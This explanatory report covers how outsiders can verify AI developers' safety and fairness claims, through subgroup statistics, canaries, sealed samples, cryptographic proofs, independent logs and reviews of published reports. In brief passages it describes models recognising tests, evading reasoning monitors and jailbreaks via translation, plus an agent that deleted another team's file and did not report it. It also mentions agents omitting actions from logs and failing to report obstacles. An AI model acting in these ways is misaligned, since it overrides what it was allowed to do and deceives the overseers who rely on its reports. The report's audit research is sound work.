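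None of these corrections covers comparisons that the auditor doesn't know about. In another simulation, Mahato and Dhungana generated 20 candidate datasets, all of them unacceptable, picked the one that looked best and tested it again. It passed 43.5% of the time when tested on the same data and 3.1% of the time on fresh data. A developer that published the most flattering of 20 ways to divide its users would gain a similar advantage.

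Auditors may be able to use fewer human reviews. In *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, Gao and Gronsbell (2025) combined a small set of cases that had known outcomes with a large set that didn't, and used a statistical model to fill in the missing outcomes. In two audits of medical data, this cut the variance of the estimates by about half, roughly as much as doubling the number of reviewed cases would. Automated graders could reduce variance as much for AI conversations if their grades predict a human reviewer's well enough.

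### Groups that overlap

Three separate subgroups are easy to check. However, each user has an age, a language and a country, and uses a particular product, so an auditor also has to check combinations, as in the race and sex example from Kearns and colleagues. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, and 20 produce more than a million.

The number of cases needed grows much more slowly. Kearns and colleagues note that the data needed to estimate all the combinations grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, so going from 10 to 20 attributes roughly doubles it. The harder part is searching for a bad subgroup, which is essentially the same problem as finding a simple rule that predicts failures slightly better than chance. If failures are unusually common in a subgroup, then membership in it helps to predict failure, and a rule that predicts failures picks out a subgroup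 where they are unusually common. Computer scientists call this problem weak agnostic learning. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can solve it in every case, even when the subgroups are simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes.

That result applies to the worst case. In practice, Kearns and colleagues found violations on a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes by using ordinary regression as a shortcut. An auditor can do the same, but failing to find a violation this way doesn't prove that none exists.

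The paper's definition of unfairness also gives less weight to small groups, because it multiplies each group's gap from the overall rate by the group's share of conversations. For minors, a failure-rate gap of 14 percentage points times a 2% share gives a score of only 0.28 points. A group with half of all conversations would get the same score from a gap of 0.56 points. Some such discount is unavoidable, because nobody can estimate a rate accurately from a handful of cases. But an auditor who set the threshold at 0.5 points would pass a system that failed minors 15% of the time.

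Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, give every group its own margin of error while keeping all the margins valid at once. They redraw the sample thousands of times by computer, record the largest error across all groups each time, and set the margins wide enough to cover it. Because they measure the errors jointly, two groups that share most of their members don't count as entirely separate comparisons. The guarantee holds for large samples, and the margins for very small groups are still wide.

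Cherian and Candès use a stricter standard for clearing a group than for flagging one. To clear groups, they limit to 5% the chance that one or more bounds are wrong. To flag them, they allow an expected 10% of the flags to be false, since a false alarm does less harm than a false assurance. They applied the flagging method to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people in 58 groups defined by race, sex and age. It flagged several groups of African-American defendants whose false positive rates were at least five percentage points above average. The two standards would suit AI audits, where auditors would use the flags to choose which subgroups get a larger sample.

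A related guarantee, *multicalibration*, applies to predicted probabilities. Suppose a developer's automated grader gives some conversations a 10% chance of being harmful. The grader is calibrated if about 10% of those conversations are harmful, and multicalibrated if this also holds within every group in a large collection. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced the idea and proved that the number of samples required need only grow with the logarithm of the number of groups, as long as the groups are large. Reducing the permitted error takes many more samples, however. For predictors of two related quantities, such as a mean and a variance, *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) showed that halving the permitted error takes about 16 times as many.

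Other methods address parts of the problem. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) chooses each query based on earlier answers to find the largest gap between groups. It can tolerate some deliberately false answers, but its groups can't overlap. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) uses standard tests for large groups and Bayesian estimates for small combinations. This gives a more realistic margin of error for a group of eight, but the margin is still wide. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) favours measures that reward developers for collecting more data. A rule that penalises only proven failures rewards them for collecting less, because eight cases from a subgroup are unlikely to prove a failure.

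Audits can easily overestimate how often an improvement for one group hides harm to people in a combination of groups. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) tested methods for making classifiers fairer on US census data. When a method narrowed a gap by race or by sex, results got worse on some measure for combinations of the two in 69.9% of cases. But retraining the unmodified classifier with a different random seed produced the same pattern 55.0% of the time, and one method accounted for almost all of the difference between the two rates. An auditor who finds a worse result in one of many small groups should repeat the measurement before blaming the system.

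### When nobody recorded the group

Stratified sampling depends on labels that might not exist. US lenders, for example, may not collect an applicant's race for credit cards or car loans. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) describes the usual substitute, which is to estimate race from a person's surname and address. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used this method in a case against Ally Bank that ended in a $98 million settlement.

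Such guesses can make a disparity look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose an AI developer's age classifier labels 2,000 conversations as minors' and is wrong about half of them. If the errors are random, the labelled group will have a failure rate of about 7.8%, halfway between the minors' 15% and the adults' 0.6%. But if the classifier tends to mistake distressed adults for minors, and the model also handles distressed adults badly, the labels could show a gap even if age makes no difference. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) found both masked and spurious disparities in audits that rely on estimated race.

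Kallus and colleagues proved that data of this kind can't determine the true disparity except under unrealistically strong conditions. They recommend reporting the whole range of values that fit the data, much like the bounds on subgroup counts in the previous section.

For example, suppose a developer has 1,800 conversations with known minors, of which 90 failed, and 10,000 conversations with people of unknown age, of which 200 failed. The failure rate among known minors is 5%. If all 200 failures in the unknown group involved minors and none of the other conversations in that group did, the overall rate for minors would be 290 out of 2,000, or 14.5%. If instead all 9,800 successful conversations in that group were with minors and none of the failures were, the rate would be 0.8%. Now suppose a reliable survey shows that 2% of the unknown group, or 200 conversations, were with minors. The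 range narrows to between 4.5% and 14.5%. To find the exact rate, the auditor needs to establish ages only for the 200 failed conversations in the unknown group, because the survey already gives the number of minors.

Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, tested ranges of this kind by combining a simulated company's records with simulated census data. The true disparity fell inside the range in all 25,000 scenarios, though each had only three yes-or-no variables. The average of the possible values was close to the truth across all scenarios combined, but it was often wrong by 15 percentage points or more in individual scenarios. An auditor should therefore publish both ends of the range and not report the average as an estimate.

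Tomar proposes nine items that an audit with incomplete labels should disclose, including the number of unknown cases, whether some groups are more likely to lack labels, and how much the results change when the auditor repeats the audit. In Tomar's experiments, hiding labels changed which method the audit recommended in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels changed the recommendation even more often, in 53.8% of comparisons, but the reruns also drew different samples, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

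New York City already requires some of this. Its law on automated hiring tools makes employers publish results by sex, by race and by combinations of the two, along with the number of people whose category is unknown. But the city's rules let auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Under a similar rule for AI safety reports, the invented developer would have to report on minors if they made up exactly 2% of conversations, but could leave them out at 1.9%.

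## Experiments on verifying the data

The sample sizes in the previous section only help if the auditor sees the answers the system really gives. A developer that knows which cases an auditor will examine can improve only those answers. Letting the developer choose the cases is no safer. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) showed that an audited party can choose samples that look representative but still mislead.

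*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta had tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, run the same searches itself and deleted what it found. The regulators then saw fewer scams than the platform carried.

### Questions with known answers

A *canary* is an audit query whose true answer the auditor already knows, perhaps from asking the public product the same question earlier. If the developer gives a different answer during the audit, the auditor has evidence of tampering.

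Suppose an audit has n queries, the developer alters m of the answers, and k of the queries are canaries. Let q be the probability that the developer can't tell a canary from any other query. Each canary then exposes the developer with probability qm/n, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k.

Small lies are hard to catch this way. Godinot and colleagues calculate that altering two answers is enough to hide a gap of one percentage point in an audit of 400 queries split evenly between two groups. If q is 0.8, five canaries would catch this 2% of the time and 50 canaries 18% of the time. Larger lies are easier to catch. In the audit plan from the previous section, 61 of 405 conversations with minors failed and the limit was ten, so a developer would have to alter 51 results to pass. Ten canaries would catch that about 65% of the time.

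The formula assumes that canaries are chosen at random from the queries. An auditor can improve the chance of detection by using questions the system has already got wrong, because a dishonest developer needs to change those answers. If the developer alters 51 of 61 failures, each such canary has a 67% chance of exposing it, and three together have a 96% chance.

Godinot and colleagues designed the method for classifiers, which normally give the same answer to the same input. A language model may refuse a request once and comply the next time, so one changed answer proves little. An auditor would have to submit each canary many times before the audit and again during it, then compare the two failure rates. Even then, the rates might differ because the developer updated the model in between.

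### Hiding which answers count

Godinot and colleagues make tampering more expensive by hiding the audit questions among many others.

1. The auditor and the developer agree on a large set of candidate questions.
2. The developer answers all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, a short code that commits it to those answers without revealing them.
3. The auditor privately picks a random subset and requests those answers by *private information retrieval*. Each request is an encrypted list with a one at the position of the wanted answer and zeros everywhere else. The developer's server combines this list with its table of answers without decrypting it, and only the auditor can read the result.
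4. The auditor uses the digest to check that the answers came from the original table, then calculates the rates for each group.

The developer doesn't learn which answers counted, and the auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit. Retrieval takes about 0.12 seconds per request for a one-gigabyte table.

Godinot and colleagues tested the idea on records of credit-card defaults, the COMPAS reoffending data and tweets labelled for hate speech. They trained a classifier on each dataset and made seven comparisons between groups, defined by attributes such as race, gender and language. In each comparison, a simulated developer tried to hide half of the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions. The table gives results for three of the comparisons, with 50 canaries.

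| Data and attribute | Smallest group's share | Answers altered, ordinary audit | Answers altered, hidden audit | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 34% | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| Credit cards, gender | 40% | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| Tweets, language | 8% | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

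Hiding the questions roughly doubled the chance of detection in most cases. It made little practical difference for the tweets, where the smallest language group had only 8% of the cases. A few altered answers can greatly change a small group's rate, and the original gap of 0.8 percentage points left little to hide. Minors in the invented developer's data are a much smaller group, at 2%, but their gap is far larger.

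The doubling comes largely from the set-up. A developer that doesn't know which answers count needs a safety margin to be confident of passing. In all seven comparisons, it alters about as many answers as it would take to remove the gap entirely, which is twice what it set out to hide. If it accepted roughly even odds of passing, it could alter the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit, and the canaries would catch it no more often. The detection rates are also calculated from the formula, and nobody has tested the method on a company that had a reason to cheat.

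Another weakness is that the developer knows the whole candidate set is for an audit, so it can handle every question in the set more carefully than it handles its users' questions.

### Sealed samples of real use

deVadoss's solution is to audit real traffic. Before a period of use begins, the auditor randomly chooses which conversations to examine, by their position in the queue, and publishes a commitment to the list. The commitment works like a sealed envelope, in that nobody can read the list yet and the auditor can't change it later. When the period ends, the auditor opens the envelope and an independent reviewer grades the chosen conversations. The system can't behave better on the audited cases because nothing distinguishes them at the time.

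deVadoss compared this with a conventional audit in a simulation. The system failed 6% of the time in real use, above a limit of 5%, but failed 60% less often whenever it recognised a test. Each audit had 400 cases. With a sealed sample, the probability of false certification was 0.002. With separate test traffic, it was 0.087 if the system recognised half of the tests and 0.743 if it recognised all of them. Even a system that failed 10% of the time would pass with probability 0.122 if it recognised every test.

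These figures depend on the assumed 60% improvement, and deVadoss didn't test a language model. But the problem is real for AI developers, given how often Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested.

A sealed sample also needs protection after the conversations take place. deVadoss notes that a developer that controls the grading can corrupt the result. The developer could do the same by editing the transcripts before handing them over, unless someone else had kept a copy or a digital fingerprint of each one. To study a small subgroup such as minors, an auditor would have to seal a separate sample for it.

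### Penalties for a misdeclared mixture

Before a system is released, there is no real traffic to sample, so an auditor may have to rely on the mixture of contexts that the developer declares. deVadoss proposes that a regulator later compare the declaration with actual use and charge a penalty for the difference. For each observed conversation, the regulator takes the declared shares of all the contexts, subtracts 1 from the share of the context that occurred, and adds up the squares. On average, this score is lowest when the declared shares are true, and errors in the shares raise it by the sum of their squares.

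In the earlier example, a developer declared that 90% of use was in the safer of two settings when the true share was 50%. Both declared shares are wrong by 0.4, so the average score rises by 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. The regulator multiplies the score by a penalty weight. If that weight is five times the value of the certificate, the lie raises the average penalty by 1.6 times the certificate's value. An error of one percentage point would raise it by only a thousandth of the certificate's value, so the developer might still benefit from a small exaggeration.

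deVadoss simulated 500 cases, each with eight contexts and failure rates between 1% and 12%. In each case, the developer chose between the truth and various degrees of exaggeration, according to which paid best.

| Penalty weight, as a multiple of the certificate's value | Truthful declarations | Average share of use misdeclared | Chance of certifying a system above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 62.2% | 45.7% |
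| 1 | 38.0% | 33.0% | 34.2% |
| 2 | 62.2% | 14.6% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 87.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

At a weight of ten, about one developer in eight still lied, but by so little that unsafe systems passed about as rarely as they would have with honest declarations. Making every developer honest would take a far larger weight. In one simulated case, telling the truth became the best choice only at a weight of 939.

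The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the simulated results. deVadoss proved that the failure rate a developer can hide falls at least in proportion to the square root of the penalty weight. With eight contexts, failure rates from 1% to 12% and a weight of ten, the proof guarantees only that the developer hides at most 4.9 percentage points, almost as much as the 5% limit.

The regulator also needs a count of actual use from someone other than the developer. deVadoss suggests cloud platforms and app stores, but a developer that runs its own chat product may have the only complete count. If an auditor has reliable counts, it can recalculate the overall failure rate with the true mixture. The penalty is therefore most useful for keeping developers honest in their declarations before those counts exist.

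### Audits with privacy-protected data

Real conversations contain private information, so a developer can have a good reason to withhold them. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) tested how well auditors can measure racial gaps with limited data. They trained one model to predict reoffending among people on parole in the US state of Georgia and another to predict public health insurance coverage in New York State. They measured the racial gap in each model's predictions and created a version of each case with a much larger gap. They then repeated the measurements with restricted or damaged data and counted how often the estimates stayed within the 95% range obtained from the full audit data.

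One form of restricted data was a table counting correct and incorrect predictions for each group, protected by *differential privacy*. This method adds random noise to the counts so that they reveal very little about any one person. A lower value of the parameter epsilon means more noise. Another form was synthetic data, which are artificial records that a program generates to imitate the real ones.

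| What the auditor received | Estimates within the expected range, across the four cases |
|---|---|
| Full tables, moderate noise (epsilon 1) | 100% |
| Full tables, heavy noise (epsilon 0.05) | 63% to 99% |
| Individual records, random 30% sample | 64% to 72% |
| Individual records, 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 49% to 95% |
| Individual records, 20% of key values missing for that group | under 1% to 24% |
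| Synthetic records, three generators | under 1% to 7% |

Estimates from the random samples usually led to the right conclusion even when they fell outside the range. Synthetic data did worse because it consistently understated the gap. Data from one generator, PrivBayes, made it look as if the groups fared equally, whatever the true gap was. A developer could give an auditor such data in good faith and still conceal a serious disparity.

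The noisy tables did very well with thousands of cases but less well with fewer. When Zaccour and colleagues cut the data to 1,000 cases, only 20% of estimates for the insurance model and 52% for the reoffending model stayed within the range, at an epsilon of 1 and with large gaps. Small subgroups would have the same problem.

However, noise does little to help a dishonest developer hide false counts. At an epsilon of 0.05, it typically changes a count by about 20. If the invented developer reported 20 failures among minors instead of 300, the chance that noise alone had lowered the count that far would be less than one in a million. But the auditor would need evidence from outside the noisy table that the true count was 300. Zaccour and colleagues added noise to true counts, so they did not test whether an auditor could detect false ones. They recommend publishing noisy tables in addition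 to giving auditors access to individual records.

### What proofs and secure hardware establish

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the private data behind it. The developer first commits to its model or data, then proves that it carried out a calculation correctly on that same model or data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems for proving that a committed model produced an output from a given input, that a developer performed each training step on the committed data, or that the training had a certain property, such as a declared amount of privacy noise.

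None of these proofs shows where the data came from. Suppose the invented developer relabels 280 of the minors' 300 failed conversations as adult chat and commits to the altered file. It can then produce a valid proof that 20 of the 1,720 conversations labelled as minors' failed, a rate of 1.2%, even though the breakdown is false.

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, point out that many cryptographic certificates apply only to the data used in the audit, and a developer that knows those data in advance can prepare for them. They found six of nine published schemes at least partly vulnerable. They propose using fresh test data that are independent of both the model and its training.

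Another difficulty with safety figures is that somebody has to judge whether a response was harmful. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) studied proofs that depend on such outside judgements or measurements. They proved that no method can keep the private data secret in every such case, even if the checker has plenty of time. Their simplified example is a secret drug molecule that must pass a series of laboratory tests. To confirm a result, a partner has to ask the laboratory about the molecule, so the partner must know what it is.

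The problem goes away if the outside source signs its answers. An independent grader could sign a verdict on each conversation, and the developer could then prove the failure rate without showing anyone else the text. The auditor would have to trust the grader to sign only genuine verdicts and to keep the signing key safe. The grader would also not know about conversations the developer never submitted.

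Secure hardware can serve a similar purpose with less mathematics. A *trusted execution environment* is a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the computer's owner can't read or alter. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the developer loads an encrypted model into one, and the auditor loads encrypted test code and questions. The test runs inside, and the hardware signs a statement that ties the result to fingerprints of the model, code and questions. Users can later check that they are using the model that was tested. This setup protects the developer's model from the auditor and the auditor's questions from the developer.

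Schnabl and colleagues ran three standard benchmarks on a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small language model from Meta. The secure version cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with $2.61 on similar hardware without the protection and $0.12 on a graphics processor. It was about 48 times as expensive as running on the graphics processor, but they expected secure graphics processors to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

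The auditor still has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to attack several such systems. The signed statement covers only what the test code produces, which in this design is a single aggregate result, so an auditor who wants a reliable breakdown has to write the code to output one. If the developer supplied past conversations as the input, the fingerprint would show which file was used, but not whether anyone had removed or altered conversations beforehand.

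### Records that the developer does not control

Missing records are a problem for every method that starts from the developer's own files. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves this for logs of an AI agent's actions. If an agent takes a forbidden action and leaves it out of the log, the log is identical to one from a history in which the agent took only the permitted actions. No rule that uses only the log can distinguish the two histories. Digital signatures don't help, because they protect only the entries that exist. The transcripts that Anthropic overlooked in July could have had valid signatures and still been missing from its search.

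The auditor therefore needs a second record that somebody else keeps. Zhao and colleagues give an invented example in which an agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, while the company's mail server shows four. The mismatch reveals an email missing from the log, but not who sent it, since a person may have used the same account. One well-documented violation refutes a claim that an agent always followed a rule, but confirming the claim requires an independent record that would have shown any violation.

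*Hearsay* (2026) describes how to build such a record for the software that runs an AI agent. A separate process logs every request the software sends to the model and every reply. The auditor then looks for entries that appear only in this outside log, which indicate omissions, and entries that appear only in the software's own record, which indicate inventions or rewriting. Zhao and colleagues report that the outside log exposed all 28 omissions and fabrications they had planted, while a tamper-evident chain of entries in the software's own log exposed none.

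The comparison has to be automatic, because people who simply received the outside log did no better at answering questions about what had happened than people without it. Much of what they cited was the agent's own account, and the log could confirm only that the agent had given that account, not that it was true. An AI developer that ran both the agent and the outside log could falsify both, so a customer or an auditor would have to keep the outside log.

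Users could keep part of the record themselves. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) presents a system for checking whether classifiers treat groups equally, in which each user sends the auditor a cryptographic commitment to their query. If the company edits the query before the audit, it no longer matches the commitment. The company also proves in zero knowledge that it answered a sample of the queries with the certified model. The proof took under ten seconds per query for a network with 42.5 million parameters, but language models are often thousands of times larger and produce long texts instead of a single score.

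With a similar system for a chat product, the auditor could notice if the developer left conversations out by counting the commitments. The auditor would also know if the developer had changed a user's recorded age from 15 to 25. But if a 15-year-old had claimed to be 25 when signing up, the commitment would preserve the false age, and the auditor would count the conversation as an adult's.

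## What outside checks of AI developers' reports have found

Most of the methods in the previous section are still experimental. Outsiders have checked AI developers' safety reports in simpler ways, by cataloguing what the reports leave out, rerunning some of the developers' tests and running tests of their own. METR has also reviewed parts of one report with the company's help.

### What developers break down

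The largest survey of these reports, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), covers model releases up to the third quarter of 2025. It examined 186 reports that developers published at release and 183 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It scored each source on how much detail it gave about seven topics. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 enough detail to understand the result properly. Developers' reports averaged 0.72 and outside evaluations 2.62.

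The two most relevant of the seven topics are "sensitive content", which includes toxic output, and "performance disparity", which means that a model works less well for some groups than for others. The table gives average scores for three leading developers, with the number of outside evaluations in brackets.

| Developer | Sensitive content, own reports | Sensitive content, outsiders | Performance disparity, own reports | Performance disparity, outsiders |
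|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.33 | 2.9 (98) | 0.67 | 3.0 (34) |
| Google | 1.80 | 2.7 (114) | 1.20 | 3.0 (35) |
| OpenAI | 1.29 | 2.8 (263) | 1.18 | 3.0 (76) |

The survey measured detail, not accuracy, and its method explains part of the gap. A developer that published nothing on a topic scored zero for it, while an academic who studied only toxic output lost no marks for ignoring the other six topics. Reuel and colleagues also kept only peer-reviewed papers from their main literature search, and peer reviewers tend to insist on a description of the method. The bracketed numbers are inflated because a study that tested several models counts several times.

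Comparing one developer's reports over time avoids these problems. Google's score for performance disparity was 3 for PaLM 2 in May 2023, 2 for Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5, and 0 for Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5. Google stopped reporting such differences even though it had shown that it could report them in detail.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed people who worked for developers. One said that companies consider bias but that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". The same person confirmed that companies often run these evaluations only when they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. The interviews were anonymous and weren't meant to be representative. They show a motive for leaving out unflattering subgroup results, which is selective presentation if the omission misleads readers, but they contain no evidence that anyone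 altered a figure.

Some reports from 2026 have more breakdowns. Anthropic's September card separates the API from claude.ai, and OpenAI now tests how its models treat users under 18. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI claims that Astra applies age-appropriate limits more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also claims a "Pareto improvement" on two overall measures, meaning that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones.

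Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added a caution that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. It also clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model. This matters because a model can do well on a test that resembles its training and still behave badly elsewhere.

The lack of results by language is a clear gap. If each of the seven languages in Anthropic's September card had a seventh of the messages, the overall API failure rate of 5.33% would allow a rate as high as 37% in any one of them. There is no evidence that any rate was that high, but older models did have gaps of that size between languages. Yong, Menghini and Bach, in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), translated 520 harmful requests into other languages and found that GPT-4 gave harmful help with less than 1% of them in English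 and 53% in Zulu. GPT-4 is too old for its failure rates to be a guide to current models, but they are a good reason to want results by language.

Outside researchers may not fill this gap soon. Reuel and colleagues counted 1,566 evaluations of models from North American developers and four of models from South and Central Asia. They warn that models for languages with few digital resources get far less scrutiny than popular models.

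Figures on users in distress have a similar limitation. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first figure meant roughly 1.2 million people a week.

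Both figures are shares of all users. If minors made up 5% of users, an overall rate of 0.15% could mean any rate from 0% to 3% among minors. The under-18 tests that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 don't narrow that range, because they measure how the model behaves towards teenagers rather than how many teenagers are in distress.

### Rerunning the developers' tests

Some published figures are easy for outsiders to reproduce. Epoch AI, a research group, reproduced scores on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of very hard science questions. For each of eight developers, it took the best model it had tested itself and compared its own score with the developer's. Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch used one from another evaluator that Mistral had endorsed.

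Epoch ran its tests often enough to keep the standard error between two and about three percentage points. It then treated its own score as the true average and checked whether the published score differed from it significantly at the conventional 5% level. The last column, calculated from Epoch's standard errors, shows how large a difference had to be to count as significant.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference needed to fail |
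|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 4.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 6.3 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 6.3 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 5.5 points |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 3.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 5.1 points |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 5.3 points |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 5.3 points |

No score failed. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch's, but the average difference was only 0.7 points, which chance could easily produce. This is good evidence that these developers weren't inflating their GPQA scores by much, though a developer whose true score matched Epoch's could still have added three points without failing.

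If all three points came from a subject with a tenth of the questions, that subject's score would be 30 points too high. Epoch compared only totals, so its results would have been the same if a developer had moved wrong answers from one subject to another.

GPQA scores are also much easier to check than most safety figures. Each question has one right answer, and anyone with the questions and access to the model can repeat the test. An outsider can't rerun a test of harmful requests if the developer keeps the prompts private, and even with the prompts, two graders may disagree about whether an answer was harmful.

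The incentives also differ. Developers want a high score on GPQA, but on a test of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, a low score makes it easier to justify releasing the model. A developer that gives the model poor tools or too few attempts will get a low score without altering any data. Researchers call the work of getting a model to show its full ability *elicitation*.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) collects cases where better elicitation changed the result substantially. On some tasks from RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had measured 0.51 for the same model. Anthropic measured 0.24 for its newer Sonnet 3.7, so the gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was about ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic noted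 that its scores weren't directly comparable to METR's.

Outside researchers redid some of Meta's hacking tests, and the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind corrected its own score on its only test of AI research ability from about 0.15 to about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow the model several attempts.

All three original scores made the models look less capable, and so safer, than the later scores did. But Stein-Perlman was looking for underestimates and describes the examples as cherry-picked, so they don't show how common the problem is. They also don't show that the low scores were intentional. Poor results are easy to get by accident, and Stein-Perlman accepts that Meta's model wasn't dangerous. The examples do show that Epoch's reassuring result doesn't extend to tests where a low score benefits the developer.

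Stein-Perlman's main complaint is that developers published scores without explaining what score would have worried them. In its report on Claude Opus 4, for example, Anthropic gave counts for one group of hacking challenges. For three larger simulated networks, it stated only that Opus 4 had generally done better than Sonnet 3.7, which had already succeeded on two of the three. Anthropic had also warned when it released Sonnet 3.7 that one biology test had become too easy for its results to rule out danger. It used the test again in its next report without repeating the warning.

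The complaint still applies in late 2026. In a biology trial of Claude Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't reached its next danger threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what number would have changed the company's conclusion, which an auditor couldn't learn by confirming the trial's figures.

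Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that developers should report both what a model can do without safeguards and how it behaves with them. Most of the companies they looked at reported only one. To show why both matter, they gave four models weapons-related chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals, then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests.

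| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

o1 looks as dangerous as GPT-4o if only knowledge is compared, and much like Claude and Gemini if only compliance is compared, although it would be a bigger problem if someone got around its safeguards. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so the mild questions were only a substitute. The models are also old. But any report that publishes results for only one of the two conditions can have the same gap.

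### What METR learned from the private version

An outsider can rerun a test with only access to the model, but checking a risk report requires knowing what the company knows. METR's October 2026 review shows how much difference that knowledge can make.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

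Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. After seeing them, METR thought that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So people who read only the public version would have thought too highly of the monitoring, even if every sentence in that version was true.

Whether this counts as selective presentation is debatable. Anthropic clearly had the examples, which changed the view of at least one careful reader. But they didn't change METR's overall conclusion about the risk, and a company can have legitimate reasons to keep details of its monitoring private. Examples also can't replace a breakdown, because they can show that monitoring has weaknesses but not how often it fails or whether it fails more in some settings than in others.

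METR's second review, in November, disagreed with Anthropic more directly, finding that the company's report had understated how much AI was speeding up its research. In a separate assessment that month, Mowshowitz reports, METR gave a single estimate for the whole company, a speed-up of about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3 times.

### When summaries cover different things

A reader who wanted to know how well GPT-6.2 Astra behaves could have found two quite different summaries by early December 2026.

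OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

"Most tests" is a weak summary because it depends on which tests the developer chose to run and counts them all equally. Someone who relies on an agent to admit that it couldn't find a file will care much more about those two tests than about the rest. OpenAI did disclose the decline. It also reported, in system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) had worsened during development, and that it had adjusted both models in response.

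Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that an unchanged score means OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. He may be right, but the scores can't show whether the model behaves worse in real use, or by how much.

The other summary was far more favorable to Astra. In December, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own safety tests, on which Astra cheated less than any other model. One of the tests measures *reward hacking*, in which an agent satisfies the scoring system without doing the task properly. In one case, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

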